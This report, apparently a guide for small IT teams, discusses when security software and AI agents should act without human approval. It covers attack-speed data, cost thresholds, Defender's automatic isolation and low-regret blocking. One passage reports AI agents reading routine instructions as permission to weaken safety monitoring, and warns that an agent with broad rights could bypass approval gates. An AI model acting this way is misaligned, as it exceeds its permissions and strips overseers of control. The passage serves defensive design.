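An attacker can deliberately trigger wrong automated actions. Suppose a firm's sign-in names follow the pattern firstname.lastname, and its software disables any account after ten wrong passwords. An attacker who copies 40 names from the company website can lock out all 40 people with 400 wrong guesses.

Automatic address blocking has a similar weakness. Some kinds of network traffic carry a sender address that the receiving system does not verify. An attacker could send traffic that resembles an attack under the forged address of the firm's payment provider. If the firewall blocks that address, the web shop can no longer take payments.

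This argument follows from how such rules work, whether or not attackers often use the trick against small firms. An approval gate is a good defence because forty requests to disable accounts within ten minutes should make an approver suspicious. At night, a rule that refuses any request nobody answers in time would leave everyone able to sign in. But the attacker could then flood the approver with false alerts to hide a real one. LimaCharlie's limit of one request per computer per hour would not prevent this if each false alert concerned a different computer.

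A small team can get most of the protection without requiring approval. It can lock accounts for only 15 minutes at a time, or instead block the address that the wrong passwords come from. It can also keep a list of addresses that the software must never block, as Huynh and colleagues do in their campus prototype, and include the payment provider. It should exempt one well-protected administrator account from automatic disabling, because if an attacker locked out all three administrators, nobody could undo the other lockouts. With these settings, the risk of attackers deliberately triggering lockouts or blocks adds little to the case for approving every action.

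### Who answers for the decision

When an action turns out to be wrong, somebody has to explain it to the employee who missed a deadline or the customer whose order disappeared. Supporters of approval want whoever has to give that explanation to have made the decision.

Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to decide who has authority before an incident. They write that most incident response policies state which roles may confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment. An organisation's leaders may also have authority over high-impact actions, such as shutting down a critical service. The people responsible for an affected system may have useful views on what to restore first.

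A person can take responsibility for a rule, and for everything the software does under it, without deciding on each action as it happens. The Australian Signals Directorate considers it essential to name an accountable "System Owner", who oversees the platform and authorises changes to it. That role covers the configuration and does not include approving each isolation.

In a small firm, the managing director could sign a single page that allows the software to isolate any employee's laptop and names the administrator who maintains the rule. That page would show who had accepted the risk more clearly than a record of which administrator approved the isolation. If the firm uses MDR, the contract has to include the same permission and name who maintains the rule. The Australian Signals Directorate tells executives to pay special attention to how such contracts divide responsibility and liability.

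Accountability remains a good reason for approval when the action is a business decision. Taking the web shop offline on the Saturday before Christmas may be right, but an IT administrator should not have to make that decision alone. The owner may want to know how strong the evidence is before giving up a day's sales. A small firm probably has only a handful of systems like this, and each needs a named decision-maker who can be reached by phone at weekends.

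AI agents make it harder to take responsibility in advance. An agent chooses its own steps instead of following those written in a playbook, so the person who switched it on may never have considered the action it takes. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports that 39% of respondents to a survey by the AI security company Dropzone AI used AI in full production for tasks such as incident response and threat hunting. ABC News reported that, in October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

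An approval gate can contain this risk if the agent has no permission to change or bypass it. An agent with full administrator rights could isolate a server without using the playbook that includes the gate. A small firm should therefore check what the agent's account can do before relying on an approval setting. Narrow permissions also reduce the need for approval, because an agent with no rights over the web shop's server cannot disconnect it by mistake.

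### What official guidance asks for

The Australian guidance covers both SOAR platforms and security information and event management (SIEM) platforms, which collect and analyse logs. It has wide official backing. CISA's *Guidance for SIEM and SOAR Implementation* describes it as joint work by the US cyber security agency, its Australian counterpart and other partners. Intelligence Community News' *NSA and partners publish SIEM and SOAR implementation guidance* lists the FBI and agencies from Canada, the UK, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, the Czech Republic and Singapore among those that put their names to it.

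To address wrong automated actions, the agencies recommend careful configuration, continual adjustment and regular exercises to confirm that the platform responds as intended. They describe automated actions as a complement to human responders but do not require a person to approve each one. Their examples of automated response include quarantining a system, blocking network traffic and revoking credentials, all of which can interrupt work.

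Nelson and colleagues do not require prior approval for containment either. They advise organisations to consider authorising an outside provider to contain certain attacks automatically, as well as automating some containment themselves.

Their firmer recommendation is to have the option of containment by hand, "instead of or in addition to" automatic measures. A firm can meet it without making the software wait for approval, as long as an administrator can use the security console to isolate a laptop.

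NIST's catalogue of security controls also includes, under *IR-4 Incident Handling*, a configurable capability to disable a system automatically when software detects security violations that the organisation has defined in advance. Organisations are to consider whether such a shutdown would conflict with their plans for keeping operations running, as it could for a firm whose web shop runs on one server.

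The advice that affects a small team most is the Australian warning against using SOAR without experienced security staff, which applies with or without an approval gate. The agencies want an organisation to get accurate alerts before automating its responses. When a rule is inaccurate, requiring approval protects users from wrong actions but sends every false alarm to the same three people.

Official advice also recognises the danger of waiting. Nelson and colleagues warn that when a team delays containment to divert an attacker into a monitored environment and gather evidence, the attacker could gain further access or compromise other systems. An approval request that waits from Friday evening until Monday morning gives an attacker the same opportunity, without the evidence that monitoring could provide.

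## The case for acting first and reviewing afterwards

When review comes after action, the software isolates the employee's laptop at 3 a.m. on Sunday without asking, and an administrator checks the evidence at 8 a.m. on Monday. Supporters argue that attackers move faster than people answer requests and that an administrator can undo most containment with one command. They add that losing a laptop for a few hours harms a firm much less than giving an intruder a whole weekend to work.

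A reviewer also has an easier job than an approver. While an approval request is open, the attacker can use every minute the approver spends phoning the employee or reading logs. Once the laptop is off the network, an administrator can spend an hour on the same checks. However, every wrong action takes effect and lasts until somebody reviews it.

### An old argument about response time

Cohen (1999), in *Simulating Cyber Attacks, Defenses, and Consequences*, ran millions of simulated attacks and varied, among other things, how quickly the defender detected and reacted to an attack. Vieira, Koch and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomic Intrusion Response in Distributed Computing using Big Data*, cite these results for a skilled attacker, who has almost no chance of success if the defender responds immediately, an 80% chance if the response takes about 10 hours, a 95% chance at 20 hours and near-certain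 success beyond 30.

A team that goes home at 6 p.m. and returns at 8 a.m. leaves a 14-hour gap, which falls between the 80% and 95% marks. Its 62-hour weekend gap is far longer than the scale covers. The attacker gains most of the advantage in the first ten hours, and the next ten add only 15 percentage points. On these numbers, a team that cut its response time from 20 hours to 10 would gain little. To gain more, it would need to respond within a few hours, which is hard at night without software or someone on call.

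The percentages are a poor guide for a small firm today because they come from a model of 1990s attacks and depend on how fast and skilled the model's attackers and defenders are. Cohen's summary mentions that the results are sensitive to such choices and that the paper discusses validation only briefly. The general pattern, that early hours matter more than later ones, is more believable than any single figure.

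Foo, Glause and colleagues (2008) reached a similar view in *Intrusion Response Systems* by looking at how administrators worked. After an alert, an administrator would read logs and run commands on one machine after another to find out whether the attack was still going on. Foo and colleagues concluded that this could not work in real time against attacks run by automated scripts.

Their survey also describes an early form of review after action. An add-on for the Apache web server could put a suspected attacker's address on a block list and email the details to an administrator, who would check later whether the response had worked. The add-on slowed a server function call by 30% without the email and by 80% with it.

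*When to Invest in Security?* (2017) offers a way to see what an approval gate changes. It uses three lengths of time: protection time, which the attacker needs to succeed; detection time, which the defender needs to discover the attack; and reaction time. If detection and reaction together take longer than the protection time, the attacker wins. The paper's example is a hijacked airliner. The pilot told ground control, so detection was quick, but the Swiss Air Force could not send an escort because it did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays. It also closed for lunch and at weekends.

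Most small IT teams keep roughly the same hours. Good detection software may cut their detection time to seconds, but if the response has to wait until morning for approval, their reaction time can be 14 hours. At QNET, Microsoft's software isolated a device without human approval in about two minutes.

### What the attack-speed figures measure

Recent evidence about attackers comes mostly from security companies. CrowdStrike (2026) published figures from its tracking of criminal groups. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, Google's incident response business. *Nowhere, man* (Sophos, 2026) covers 661 cases that the company's response teams handled between November 2024 and October 2025. All three companies sell defences against the attacks they describe, so they benefit when customers feel hurried. Their headline numbers also measure different things.

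| Source | Time | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | 29 minutes on average; 27 seconds at the fastest | Attacker's first access | Attacker moves to another system |
| Kutscher | 22 seconds (median) | Attacker's first access | A second criminal group receives the access |
| Kutscher | 14 days (median) | Start of the intrusion | Detection |
| Sophos | 3.4 hours (median) | Attacker's first access | Attacker tries to reach the directory server |
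| Sophos | 3 days (median) | Start of the attack | Detection |

The 29-minute average matters because isolating the first computer works best before the attacker reaches another. CrowdStrike describes the figure as a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. It covers only intrusions in which the attacker reached a second computer. An approver could often respond within 29 minutes when at a desk, but not when asleep.

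The 27-second record is weaker evidence against human approval than it seems, because automation would also have been too slow. At QNET, isolation came 128 seconds after the first alert. In a more useful case, CrowdStrike saw data leaving within four minutes of the attacker's first access. With a prompt alert, software could have cut the connection in time, but few human approvers would have acted fast enough.

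Mandiant's 22 seconds measure how quickly one criminal group passes access to a computer to another, not how quickly an attacker does damage. The first group gets in, often through a malicious advertisement, and the second carries out a worse attack, such as ransomware. In 2022, the median time before this hand-off was more than eight hours. Kutscher says it has fallen because the first group now often installs the second group's malware, or sets up a connection for that group, during the original infection. The second group then has access almost immediately, but may not use it for hours or days.

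Earlier compromises of this kind were the starting point for 10% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated, but for 30% of its ransomware cases, twice the share in 2024. A small team that received an alert about common malware at 11 p.m. used to have a fair chance that no dangerous attacker would arrive before morning, but it has lost that grace period. Kutscher now advises treating routine malware alerts as signs that a second intrusion is coming, and cleaning up before an attacker starts working on the network by hand.

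Sophos's cases are the closest match for organisations with small IT teams, because 56% involved organisations with 250 employees or fewer. The directory server in its figures runs Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts and computers. An attacker who controls this server can usually control everything that depends on it. The median of 3.4 hours before the first attempt on it is plenty of time for an approver in the office who answers in ten minutes, provided the alert comes early, but too short for someone who sees the request the next morning.

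Sophos also found that attackers launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours, which it defines as 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., Monday to Friday. Business hours make up only 50 of the 168 hours in a week, so 70% of attacks would fall outside them if attackers chose times at random. Attackers do seem to prefer nights, but less strongly than the 88% suggests. Better evidence of this preference comes from the 321 cases since January 2023 in which Sophos could time the start of the attack. In 37% of them, the attack began between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with the 17% expected if start times were spread evenly across the day.

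Whatever the reason for the pattern, an approver who works office hours would have been away for nearly nine in ten of those ransomware launches.

The figures describe attacks in 2025 and may already be out of date. The companies disagree about how much AI contributed to those attacks. CrowdStrike links the shorter times to attackers' use of AI, while Sophos found one verified use of generative AI by an attacker in its cases for the year, a deepfake video, and expected AI to add speed and volume first. AI models have since become much better at attacking networks, so the 29-minute average is more likely to shrink than to grow.

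### How much of that time an approver gets

All the times in the table are measured from when the attacker gets in. An approval delay starts later, when the software has detected something and sent its request. Suppose an attacker enters at 2:00 and reaches a second computer at 2:29. The approver has 27 minutes if the request goes out at 2:02, but only four if it goes out at 2:25. If the first alert comes from the second computer, it is already too late to confine the attack to the first. None of the three companies gives the time from the first reliable alert to the damage, which would show whether there is time to wait for approval.

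The QNET case has the same gap. The 128 seconds are counted from the first high-severity alerts. One part of Microsoft's account says the user opened the malicious file between 08:30 and 09:22, and another says about 09:23, the time of the alerts. If the earlier time is right, the attacker's code could have been on the device for up to 55 minutes before isolation, and the automated response accounted for only the last two. Microsoft says that waiting for a person could have let the attacker steal passwords and establish lasting access, which is plausible, but nobody can know what this attacker would have done.

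The long detection times in the table weaken the argument that acting first saves time. If an intruder goes unnoticed for three days or two weeks, removing an approval gate would not shorten that delay. In Sophos's cases, data theft typically took place 79 hours after the attack began and about two hours before anyone detected the attack, so faster isolation after detection would not have prevented the theft.

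Supporters of acting first have a good answer to part of this argument. An intruder who has spent days preparing may need only minutes for the last step, so a late alert can be the most urgent kind. The figures for detection time also leave out many attacks relevant to the comparison, because an attack that software stops in two minutes may never need an investigation.

One of Sophos's cases shows the harm a slow human response can do. An attacker tricked several employees of one company into entering their passwords and approving a sign-in. The company delayed resetting the passwords, and the attacker kept a working session. Nearly a week later, the attacker used another employee's genuine address to send a third wave of phishing emails. At least one wave reached or affected more than a fifth of the workforce, although Sophos's staff stopped the attack before it did serious damage. The company's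 priorities caused the delay, and the case involved no approval gate. Still, ending those sessions on the first day would have delayed each user by a few minutes.

The case also shows that isolating laptops is not enough. Sophos found that 67% of the attacks it investigated began with a failure of identity security, such as a stolen or guessed password. In a separate study of ransomware, Sophos (2026) found that 79% of attacks began this way. An attacker with a stolen password can sign in from a different computer, so software that acts first also needs to be able to disable accounts or end sessions. Microsoft says of its own product that isolating only the device or only the user leaves a gap.

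### The cost of a mistake and the cost of waiting

Speed alone doesn't show that the software should act first. The firm also has to compare what it loses from a wrong isolation with what it loses by waiting. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *D* the extra damage an attacker is expected to do during the wait, and *W* the cost of isolating the laptop by mistake. Acting first is cheaper when

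*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

Suppose a wrong isolation costs £100 in lost working time, and leaving a real attack alone overnight adds a 10% chance of an intrusion that costs £20,000, so *D* is £2,000. Acting first then costs less on average than waiting whenever the chance of a real attack is above 4.8%. A firm could isolate 19 laptops by mistake for every one that was under attack and still lose slightly less than if it had waited.

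The poor detector from the previous section, with about 100 false alerts for each true one, fails this test. Acting first would save about £20 in expected damage per alert and cost about £99 in lost work. The better version, with one false alert for each true one, passes because it would save £1,000 per alert and cost £50. The prices are invented, so the exact amounts mean little, but the comparison explains why people can disagree about the same software. Those who favour approval are often thinking of noisy alerts, while those who favour automation are thinking of reliable ones.

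Time of day affects both sides of the comparison. On a weekday afternoon, *D* is small because an approver may answer within minutes, and *W* is large because the employee is using the laptop. At 3 a.m., the wait lasts for hours and the laptop is probably idle. The case for acting first is therefore much stronger at night, and a small team could reasonably require approval only during office hours.

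The formula doesn't account for staff patience. If the feature is wrong 19 out of 20 times it cuts off a laptop, employees will ask the managing director to switch it off long before anyone works out that it was saving money.

Some research on automated response also leaves out *W*. Vieira and colleagues' prototype scores each possible response as *p* / (*c* + *t* + 1), where *p* is the chance that the response works, *c* the cost of carrying it out and *t* the time it takes. The formula favours responses that are quick, cheap and likely to work, but has no separate term for the legitimate work that a response interrupts. For an online shop, Foo and colleagues suggest measuring the value of the transactions that customers could not complete during an attack with the response software in place. This broader measure would include sales lost to the software as well as to the attacker.

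Supporters can also point out that an intrusion is usually harder to reverse than a response to one. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now target backups and the systems that manage accounts and virtual machines, so that the victim has to pay or rebuild. Sophos confirmed data theft in half of its ransomware cases. In nearly half of those, the stolen data was public within 19.5 days, and customer records can't be taken back once they are published.

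### What replaces the approver in automatic attack disruption

Automatic attack disruption, the Microsoft Defender feature that isolated the QNET device, acts without waiting for human approval. Microsoft says it is meant to contain an attack in progress and give the security team more time to deal with it fully. QNET relies on it for roughly the first five minutes of a serious incident, after which its analysts take over. In place of an approver, the feature has a high threshold for acting, a narrow choice of targets, notices to the team and ways to reverse its actions.

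The threshold applies to the whole incident. An ordinary playbook may start from one alert, but this feature combines signals from devices, accounts and other sources before acting. At QNET, two separate detection methods raised alerts within the same second. The software found malicious code running on one device and no sign that the attack had spread to others, and it selected isolation as the action most likely to stop the attack.

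Microsoft says it keeps the threshold for device isolation at 99% precision, meaning that 99 of every 100 isolations respond to a real attack. Precision counts only the cases in which the software acts, so it already accounts for the rarity of real attacks, which made the simple detector in the previous section look so bad. At that rate, a small firm with two automatic isolations a year could expect a wrong one about every 50 years. But the rate is Microsoft's own figure and an average over many customers, so a firm with unusual administrative tools might do worse.

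Software with high precision can still miss most attacks. It could reach 99% precision by acting only in the clearest cases, and Microsoft gives no matching figure for the attacks that device isolation misses. A night without automated action is therefore weak evidence that no attack occurred. For alerts below the threshold, the team still has to choose between requiring human approval and letting a playbook act on less certain evidence.

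Cyber Security News' *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Contained 120,000 & Saved 180,000 Devices From Cyberattack* repeats Microsoft's count of 120,000 compromised user accounts contained and more than 180,000 devices protected in one six-month period. These numbers show that many customers already use automatic containment, but they don't measure how often it was wrong. If the 99% rate also held for accounts, about 1,200 of the 120,000 users would have lost access by mistake.

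The restriction to workstations limits the harm from such mistakes. The early version of Microsoft's automated response left key systems alone for the same reason. In TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender 365*, Tamir of Microsoft says that stopping real ransomware earns praise, but that if he isolates machines by mistake, "I've just disrupted operations significantly".

Customers can exclude accounts and other assets from attack disruption, but Microsoft advises against it because exclusions weaken protection. In 2024, Microsoft stated that attack disruption would still act without manual approval on devices set to one of Defender's "semi" automation levels. Administrators had to select "no automated response" to keep it off a group of devices. A firm that chose "semi" because it wanted to approve every action could therefore have had a device contained without its approval.

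Notices to the team appear mainly in the Defender console. According to Microsoft's 2024 description, affected incidents carry an "Attack Disruption" tag, a yellow banner describes the action, and a diagram shows which accounts are disabled and which devices are contained. These notices help an analyst who has the console open, but a three-person team that opens it twice a week needs the same information by email, or by phone if someone uses the affected account at weekends.

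Administrators can release a device or re-enable an account from the Action center, according to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*. Microsoft recommends doing so after they have dealt with the risk and finished the investigation. If nobody releases an automatically isolated device, it reconnects when the time limit expires, even if nobody has cleaned it.

### How Defender came to act by default

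In 2017, Microsoft previewed automated response for the product now called Defender for Endpoint. It said that actions could run automatically "for simple, clear-cut cases" or wait for review. For several years, the default setting required customers to approve the removal of malicious files.

By May 2020, Microsoft was encouraging customers to give up that approval. Riggs (2020), in *Automate the boring for your SOC with automatic investigation and remediation!*, argued that doing so would free junior analysts from looking at every alert and leave more time for the alerts that needed investigation. Microsoft made full automation the default for new customers on 16 August 2020. In February 2021 it extended the change to existing customers who had signed up for preview features, but kept any automation levels that customers had already set for device groups.

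Microsoft gave three reasons, according to SecurityWeek: more accurate malware detection, better infrastructure for automated investigations and the option to undo any action. It also said that full automation had contained threats for thousands of customers. These reasons closely match the general case for reviewing afterwards, since better detection makes mistakes rarer and an undo option limits the harm they do.

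According to Microsoft, customers on full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed over a year than customers on lower levels of automation. If both groups met the same amount of malware and full automation removed all of it, customers with approval gates would have left about 29% in place. Neglect could be part of the explanation, since Defender drops removal requests that nobody answers for seven days.

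The two groups in this comparison may have differed in size, staffing or exposure to attack, because customers chose their own automation level or kept a default that depended on when they joined. Microsoft doesn't say how many harmless files full automation removed by mistake, or how many intrusions it prevented. The 40% figure is reasonable evidence that gates leave more malware on computers, but it can't show whether the extra removals were worth the mistakes.

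Removing a file is also milder than isolating a computer, because most employees would never notice it was gone. Automatic device isolation came six years after the change of default, even though the same argument supports both.

In 2026, Microsoft further reduced customers' control over automated response on devices by moving it into its always-on antivirus protection. Microsoft (2026) described the change as part of an effort to "lift the onus of protection from customers". This suits a firm with nobody to answer approval requests, but it is less suitable for one with an unusual program that Defender keeps mistaking for malware and an administrator willing to flag that program as safe in advance.

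### Mistakes that nobody notices

An undo button helps only if someone notices the mistake. People usually notice when a computer has been wrongly isolated, because the employee who can't get online complains. A wrongly deleted email usually goes unnoticed, because the employee never learns that a customer wrote and the customer assumes the firm didn't bother to reply. A wrongly blocked address might interrupt an overnight stock update that nobody checks until the shelves are stocked incorrectly.

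A team that reviews actions afterwards needs to read a list of what the software did, preferably every working morning, with one named person responsible. Actions that employees may not notice, such as deletions and blocks, deserve more attention than isolations, which employees will report anyway. If nobody reads the list, the firm will discover only the mistakes that bother someone enough to report them.

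A laptop that the software isolates by mistake at 6 p.m. on Friday could stay offline for 62 hours, unless the isolation expires first. That may not harm an office worker, but a salesperson at a weekend trade fair needs to be able to phone someone who can release the machine. The firm still needs a person on call, but that person hears only from employees whose work the software has interrupted. With one wrong isolation a week or fewer, three administrators could share the duty without much lost sleep. An approval gate would wake them for both real and false alerts, and they would have to answer before the attacker moved on.

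Even a mistake that someone reverses quickly can cause lasting losses, as the Railway outage did. Stopping a program, for example, can destroy unsaved work. The firm can reduce such losses only by making wrong actions rarer or by keeping the software away from the machines and accounts where a short interruption does lasting harm.

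## The case for approval that depends on the action

A firm that lets its software isolate laptops but not the payroll server already has more than one approval rule. Supporters of the middle position on approval want firms to set such rules deliberately, with a separate one for each kind of response action. Each rule would depend on how certain the detection is, how much work the action interrupts, how easily an administrator can undo it and which system it affects.

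Suppose the same password stealer turns up on a salesperson's laptop and on the server that processes the firm's orders. If the firm requires approval before acting on either machine, the laptop stays exposed all night for little reason. If it never requires approval, it can lose a day's orders to one false alert about the server.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that build, defend and test software, lists conditions that justify acting without approval: the action is reversible, somebody has measured an independent check on it, competent review would take longer than the time available, requests are so numerous that review would become rubber-stamping, and delay helps the attacker. Isolating a laptop at night in a small firm meets most of these conditions, though few small firms will have measured an independent check.

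### A threshold for acting at once

The previous section's comparison between acting first and waiting also gives each action its own threshold. Here *C* is the cost of a wrong action of any kind, replacing the *W* used for the laptop. As before, *p* is the chance that the alert is real and *D* is the extra loss from waiting. For now, we assume that the approver is never wrong and that their time costs nothing.

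Acting at once is then cheaper when *p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *C*. Adding *p* × *C* to both sides gives *p* × (*C* + *D*) > *C*, and therefore

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*)

Two invented cases show how much the thresholds can differ. For a laptop, a wrong isolation costs $100 and waiting overnight during a real attack costs $5,000, so the threshold is 100 / 5,100, or about 2%. For the order-processing server, a wrong isolation and the wait each cost $20,000, so the threshold is 50%.

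If an alert has a 20% chance of being real, acting at once on the laptop costs $80 on average and waiting costs $1,000. On the server, acting at once costs $16,000 on average and waiting costs $4,000. The same evidence therefore justifies isolating the laptop immediately but making a phone call about the server.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *C* to *D*, so rough estimates are enough, but the firm has to recalculate it when circumstances change. If an administrator is at their desk and answers within ten minutes, *D* for the laptop might fall to $50. The threshold then rises to 67%, and asking first becomes the better choice for most alerts. If the firm buys a standby server that can take over orders within an hour, *C* for the order server might fall to $2,000 and its threshold to 9%. The section on when approval delays cancel the benefit of automation extends the rule to account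 for approvers' mistakes and cost.

Some researchers use a score for reversibility instead of a price. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes software that repairs IT faults, and gives each possible repair a score of

1 − (*B* / *B*max) × (1 − *r*)

Here *B* is the estimated reach of the repair, *B*max is the largest reach among the repairs being considered, and *r* rates from 0 to 1 how easily someone can undo that type of repair. Restoring an earlier configuration has an *r* of 0.9, and restarting a service has an *r* of 0.1. The software acts alone if the score is at least 0.6 and otherwise asks a person. It can therefore always restore a configuration without asking, but it can restart a service without asking only if the restart's reach is less than about 44% of *B*max.

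Because the score compares each repair with the other options, adding a drastic repair to the list makes the others look safer, although they haven't changed. The score also doesn't account for the chance that the diagnosis is wrong. For a small firm, a rough estimate of what each mistake would cost is easier to explain to the managing director and doesn't depend on which other repairs are on the list.

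### Actions that do little harm when wrong

Estimating *p* is the hardest part of the calculation, but a firm can nearly skip it for some actions. When *C* is close to zero, the threshold is too, so even a weak suspicion justifies acting. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) in the US developed the "low-regret" method, which applies this idea to deciding which suspicious addresses, websites and files to block automatically.

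Frick (2021), in *Applying "Low-Regret" Methodology for Response to Indicators*, calls an action low-regret if it is very unlikely to disrupt the organisation's work, whether or not the suspicion is correct. Frick's colleague Kim Watson puts it as "it's OK to be wrong as long as you're not sorry", quoted in Route Fifty's *States testing automated, shared threat intelligence cut response time to minutes* (2020).

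The software starts with a feed of suspicious indicators. It discards likely false positives and anything that existing tools already block. If an indicator matches an allow list of addresses and files that the organisation relies on, the software sends it to a person. It then searches the organisation's own records. If nobody there has ever contacted the address or used the file, the software blocks it. Frick reports that in earlier pilot work, up to 99% of the indicators that were not false positives passed this test.

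The organisation that compiles the feed can do some of this checking for its members. Frick (2021), in *Applying "Low-Regret" Methodology for Cyber Threat Intelligence Triage*, suggests checking the age of a website's domain, since a newly registered one is less likely to be a critical resource. Another clue is that an address has only ever hosted one or two domains.

The test works best before an attack reaches the firm. Once the password stealer has contacted its server, the server's address is in the firm's records and no longer counts as unseen. The software must then run further checks or ask a person, just when a fast block would be most useful. The firm could fix this by excluding the past day's contacts from the search.

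Johns Hopkins APL's *High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (2018) applies the same thinking to other response actions. It notes that many organisations let antivirus software remove files without knowing how it selects them, yet insist on reviewing similar actions in their own playbooks. It recommends adding automation first where the threat is unconfirmed but the action would disrupt little, such as blocking an address nobody uses. Actions that could have a large impact need oversight, and if the threat is also unconfirmed, the paper advises investigating further instead of automating.

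One of its examples of a low-regret action is locking accounts after repeated failed sign-ins. That is reasonable for one account, but an attacker can use the rule to lock out 40 people at once. Regret depends on how often the software can repeat an action as well as on the action itself.

### What the trials measured

APL tested automated blocking at three financial institutions in 2018. *IACD & FS ISAC Financial Pilot Results* (Frick, 2018) reports that the manual process took almost ten hours on average from receiving a report of a suspicious indicator to blocking it and closing the ticket. The automated process took three hours and seven minutes. The software took about four minutes of that to prepare the indicator and start the response. Nearly all the rest was spent in a queue, waiting for a person to approve the block and close the ticket.

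A later trial compared human approval with full automation. For a year, Arizona, Louisiana, Massachusetts, Texas and Arizona's Maricopa County used an automated feed of low-regret indicators on live government systems. A national body that shares threat information among state and local governments also took part. StateScoop's *Automated cyberthreat intelligence pilot reduced states' response times to minutes* reports that blocking by hand often took as long as three days, automation with human approval took about eight hours, and full automation often took about three minutes.

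Approval made blocking about 160 times slower even at these state IT agencies, which had far more staff than a small firm. The comparison with manual blocking is less certain, because CISA's *Enabling Rapid Cyber Response* gives three days as the average time, while StateScoop's wording suggests it is closer to an upper limit.

Johns Hopkins APL's *New Cyber Defense Feed Protects Government Systems in Live Trial* adds that one state blocked 270,000 attacks on the day their source first appeared, and half a million over several days. Nobody knows how many of those would have succeeded against the state's other defences. A bigger omission is that none of these accounts gives the number of wrong blocks, which would show whether regret was low. Frick does report that the pilot organisations used analysts' time more efficiently by reviewing blocks afterwards than by approving each one.

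The trials are good evidence that requiring human approval adds hours even in well-staffed organisations. They provide little evidence about isolating computers or disabling accounts, because the software only blocked addresses, websites and files, most of which nobody in the organisation had ever used.

### The Security Autonomy Matrix

A firm that sets different rules for different actions needs to write them down. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) provides a table for this. Zeltser, a security specialist, designed it for AI agents, but it works equally well for playbooks. The table has one row for each security task in which a mistake would be damaging or hard to reverse. One column names the task, and the other five each record a decision.

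Zeltser's main example is an AI agent that removes phishing emails from employees' mailboxes. The right-hand column below applies this example to a small firm, using some of Zeltser's suggestions and some invented details.

| Column | What the firm decides | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Which task the row covers | Removing phishing emails from mailboxes |
| Autonomy | How independently the agent may take each kind of action | Reads and quarantines emails alone; deletes only after approval |
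| Accountable person | Who answers for what the agent does | The IT manager |
| Gate | Where a person approves, overrides or reverses an action | An administrator approves deletions and checks the quarantine every morning |
| Residual risk | What harm remains possible and what limits it | A customer's email could sit in quarantine overnight; staff can restore it |
| Reevaluation trigger | What reopens the decision, and when the row expires | Two legitimate emails removed in a quarter; a new AI model; 31 March |

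The autonomy column has five levels, which Zeltser adapted from the scale for self-driving cars. At Manual, a person does everything. At Advisory, the AI recommends and a person acts. Supervised corresponds to an approval gate. At Conditional, the AI acts within set limits and a person handles exceptions, which is close to standing authorisation. Independent corresponds to review after action. In a summary for the security training company SANS, Zeltser says the AI's authority increases most between Supervised and Conditional, because Conditional is the first level at which it can act without approval.

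The firm sets a level separately for reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, so the phishing agent can search every mailbox freely without having permission to destroy emails. Zeltser's best practical suggestion is to change the action instead of the level. If the agent moves emails to a quarantine from which an administrator can restore them, the firm can let it handle routine removals alone.

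These five classes are too coarse for some response actions. Isolating a laptop and isolating the order server would probably both count as writing, although their costs differ by a factor of 200 in the invented cases above. The matrix also lacks columns for the time of day and for what happens when nobody answers, both of which a firm without a night shift needs.

*SecODD* (2026), a framework for autonomous cyber defence, sorts actions by their consequences. Software that only gives advice faces the lightest requirements. Containment that the software can reverse within a set time needs logging, an override and a tested rollback procedure. High-impact actions, such as revoking credentials or quarantining data, need formal authorisation and independent validation.

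For a small firm, the top tier is too strict for revoking an ordinary employee's credentials. The employee needs only a few minutes to set a new password, but delaying the revocation may let an attacker with a stolen session keep working all night. The managing director could formally authorise all such revocations with one written approval, but a three-person team is unlikely to arrange independent validation as well.

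### From advice to narrow automation

A team may not want to give software this authority on the first day. Elastic describes four stages, and a firm could take laptop isolation through them one at a time:

- **Observe.** The software collects evidence about the suspicious program, and an administrator investigates and isolates the laptop by hand. The team moves on when the software reliably finds the right evidence.
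- **Recommend.** The software proposes isolating a particular laptop and explains why, but an administrator still does it. The team moves on when the recommendations are accurate enough to review quickly.
- **Approve.** The software can now isolate the laptop itself, but only after an administrator agrees. The team measures how good those decisions are, whether the isolations work and how often it has to reverse them.
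- **Automate narrowly.** The software isolates laptops without asking, but only for the type of alert that it has handled well. Administrators review exceptions and a sample of the rest.

Elastic considers the step from recommending actions to taking them with human approval the important one, because the software then gains the power to act. Zeltser puts the biggest jump one step later. Zeltser's view fits a firm with no night shift better, since software that needs approval can do very little when nobody is there to give it.

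Before a team removes a gate, Elastic advises checking how often approvers accept or change proposals, how long requests wait, how often the action and the later check succeed, and how often someone has to reverse the result. Long waits could be a reason to keep the gate, because the team may not be ready to supervise automation, or to replace it, because it may be failing at night. The team can tell which by separating requests that arrived during office hours from the rest.

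Elastic also warns against removing a gate after a handful of successful runs. This is a problem for small firms, which may see only a handful in a year. Software that is wrong a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of getting ten decisions in a row right.

For the laptop, that uncertainty hardly matters. Even if a quarter of the isolations were wrong, the chance of a real attack would be 75%, far above the 2% threshold. The firm can move laptops to automatic isolation at night after a short trial. The order server might produce one alert in several years, so the firm will never have enough alerts of its own to judge their reliability. It should keep requiring approval for the server unless the vendor or an MDR provider can supply better evidence.

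### A table for a firm of 80 people

The table below is for an invented firm with 80 employees, three IT staff and a web shop. The firm has no MDR service, and one of its administrators carries an on-call phone outside working hours. "Ask" means the software needs a person's approval before it acts. By signing the table, the managing director gives the software standing authorisation for the actions it may take at once.

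| Response action | System | Working hours | Nights and weekends | Timeout rule | Who may reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate | Employee's laptop | Ask any administrator | Act at once | 10 minutes, then isolate | Any administrator |
| Isolate | Fourth and later laptops within 24 hours | Ask the IT manager | Phone the on-call administrator | 10 minutes, then isolate | IT manager |
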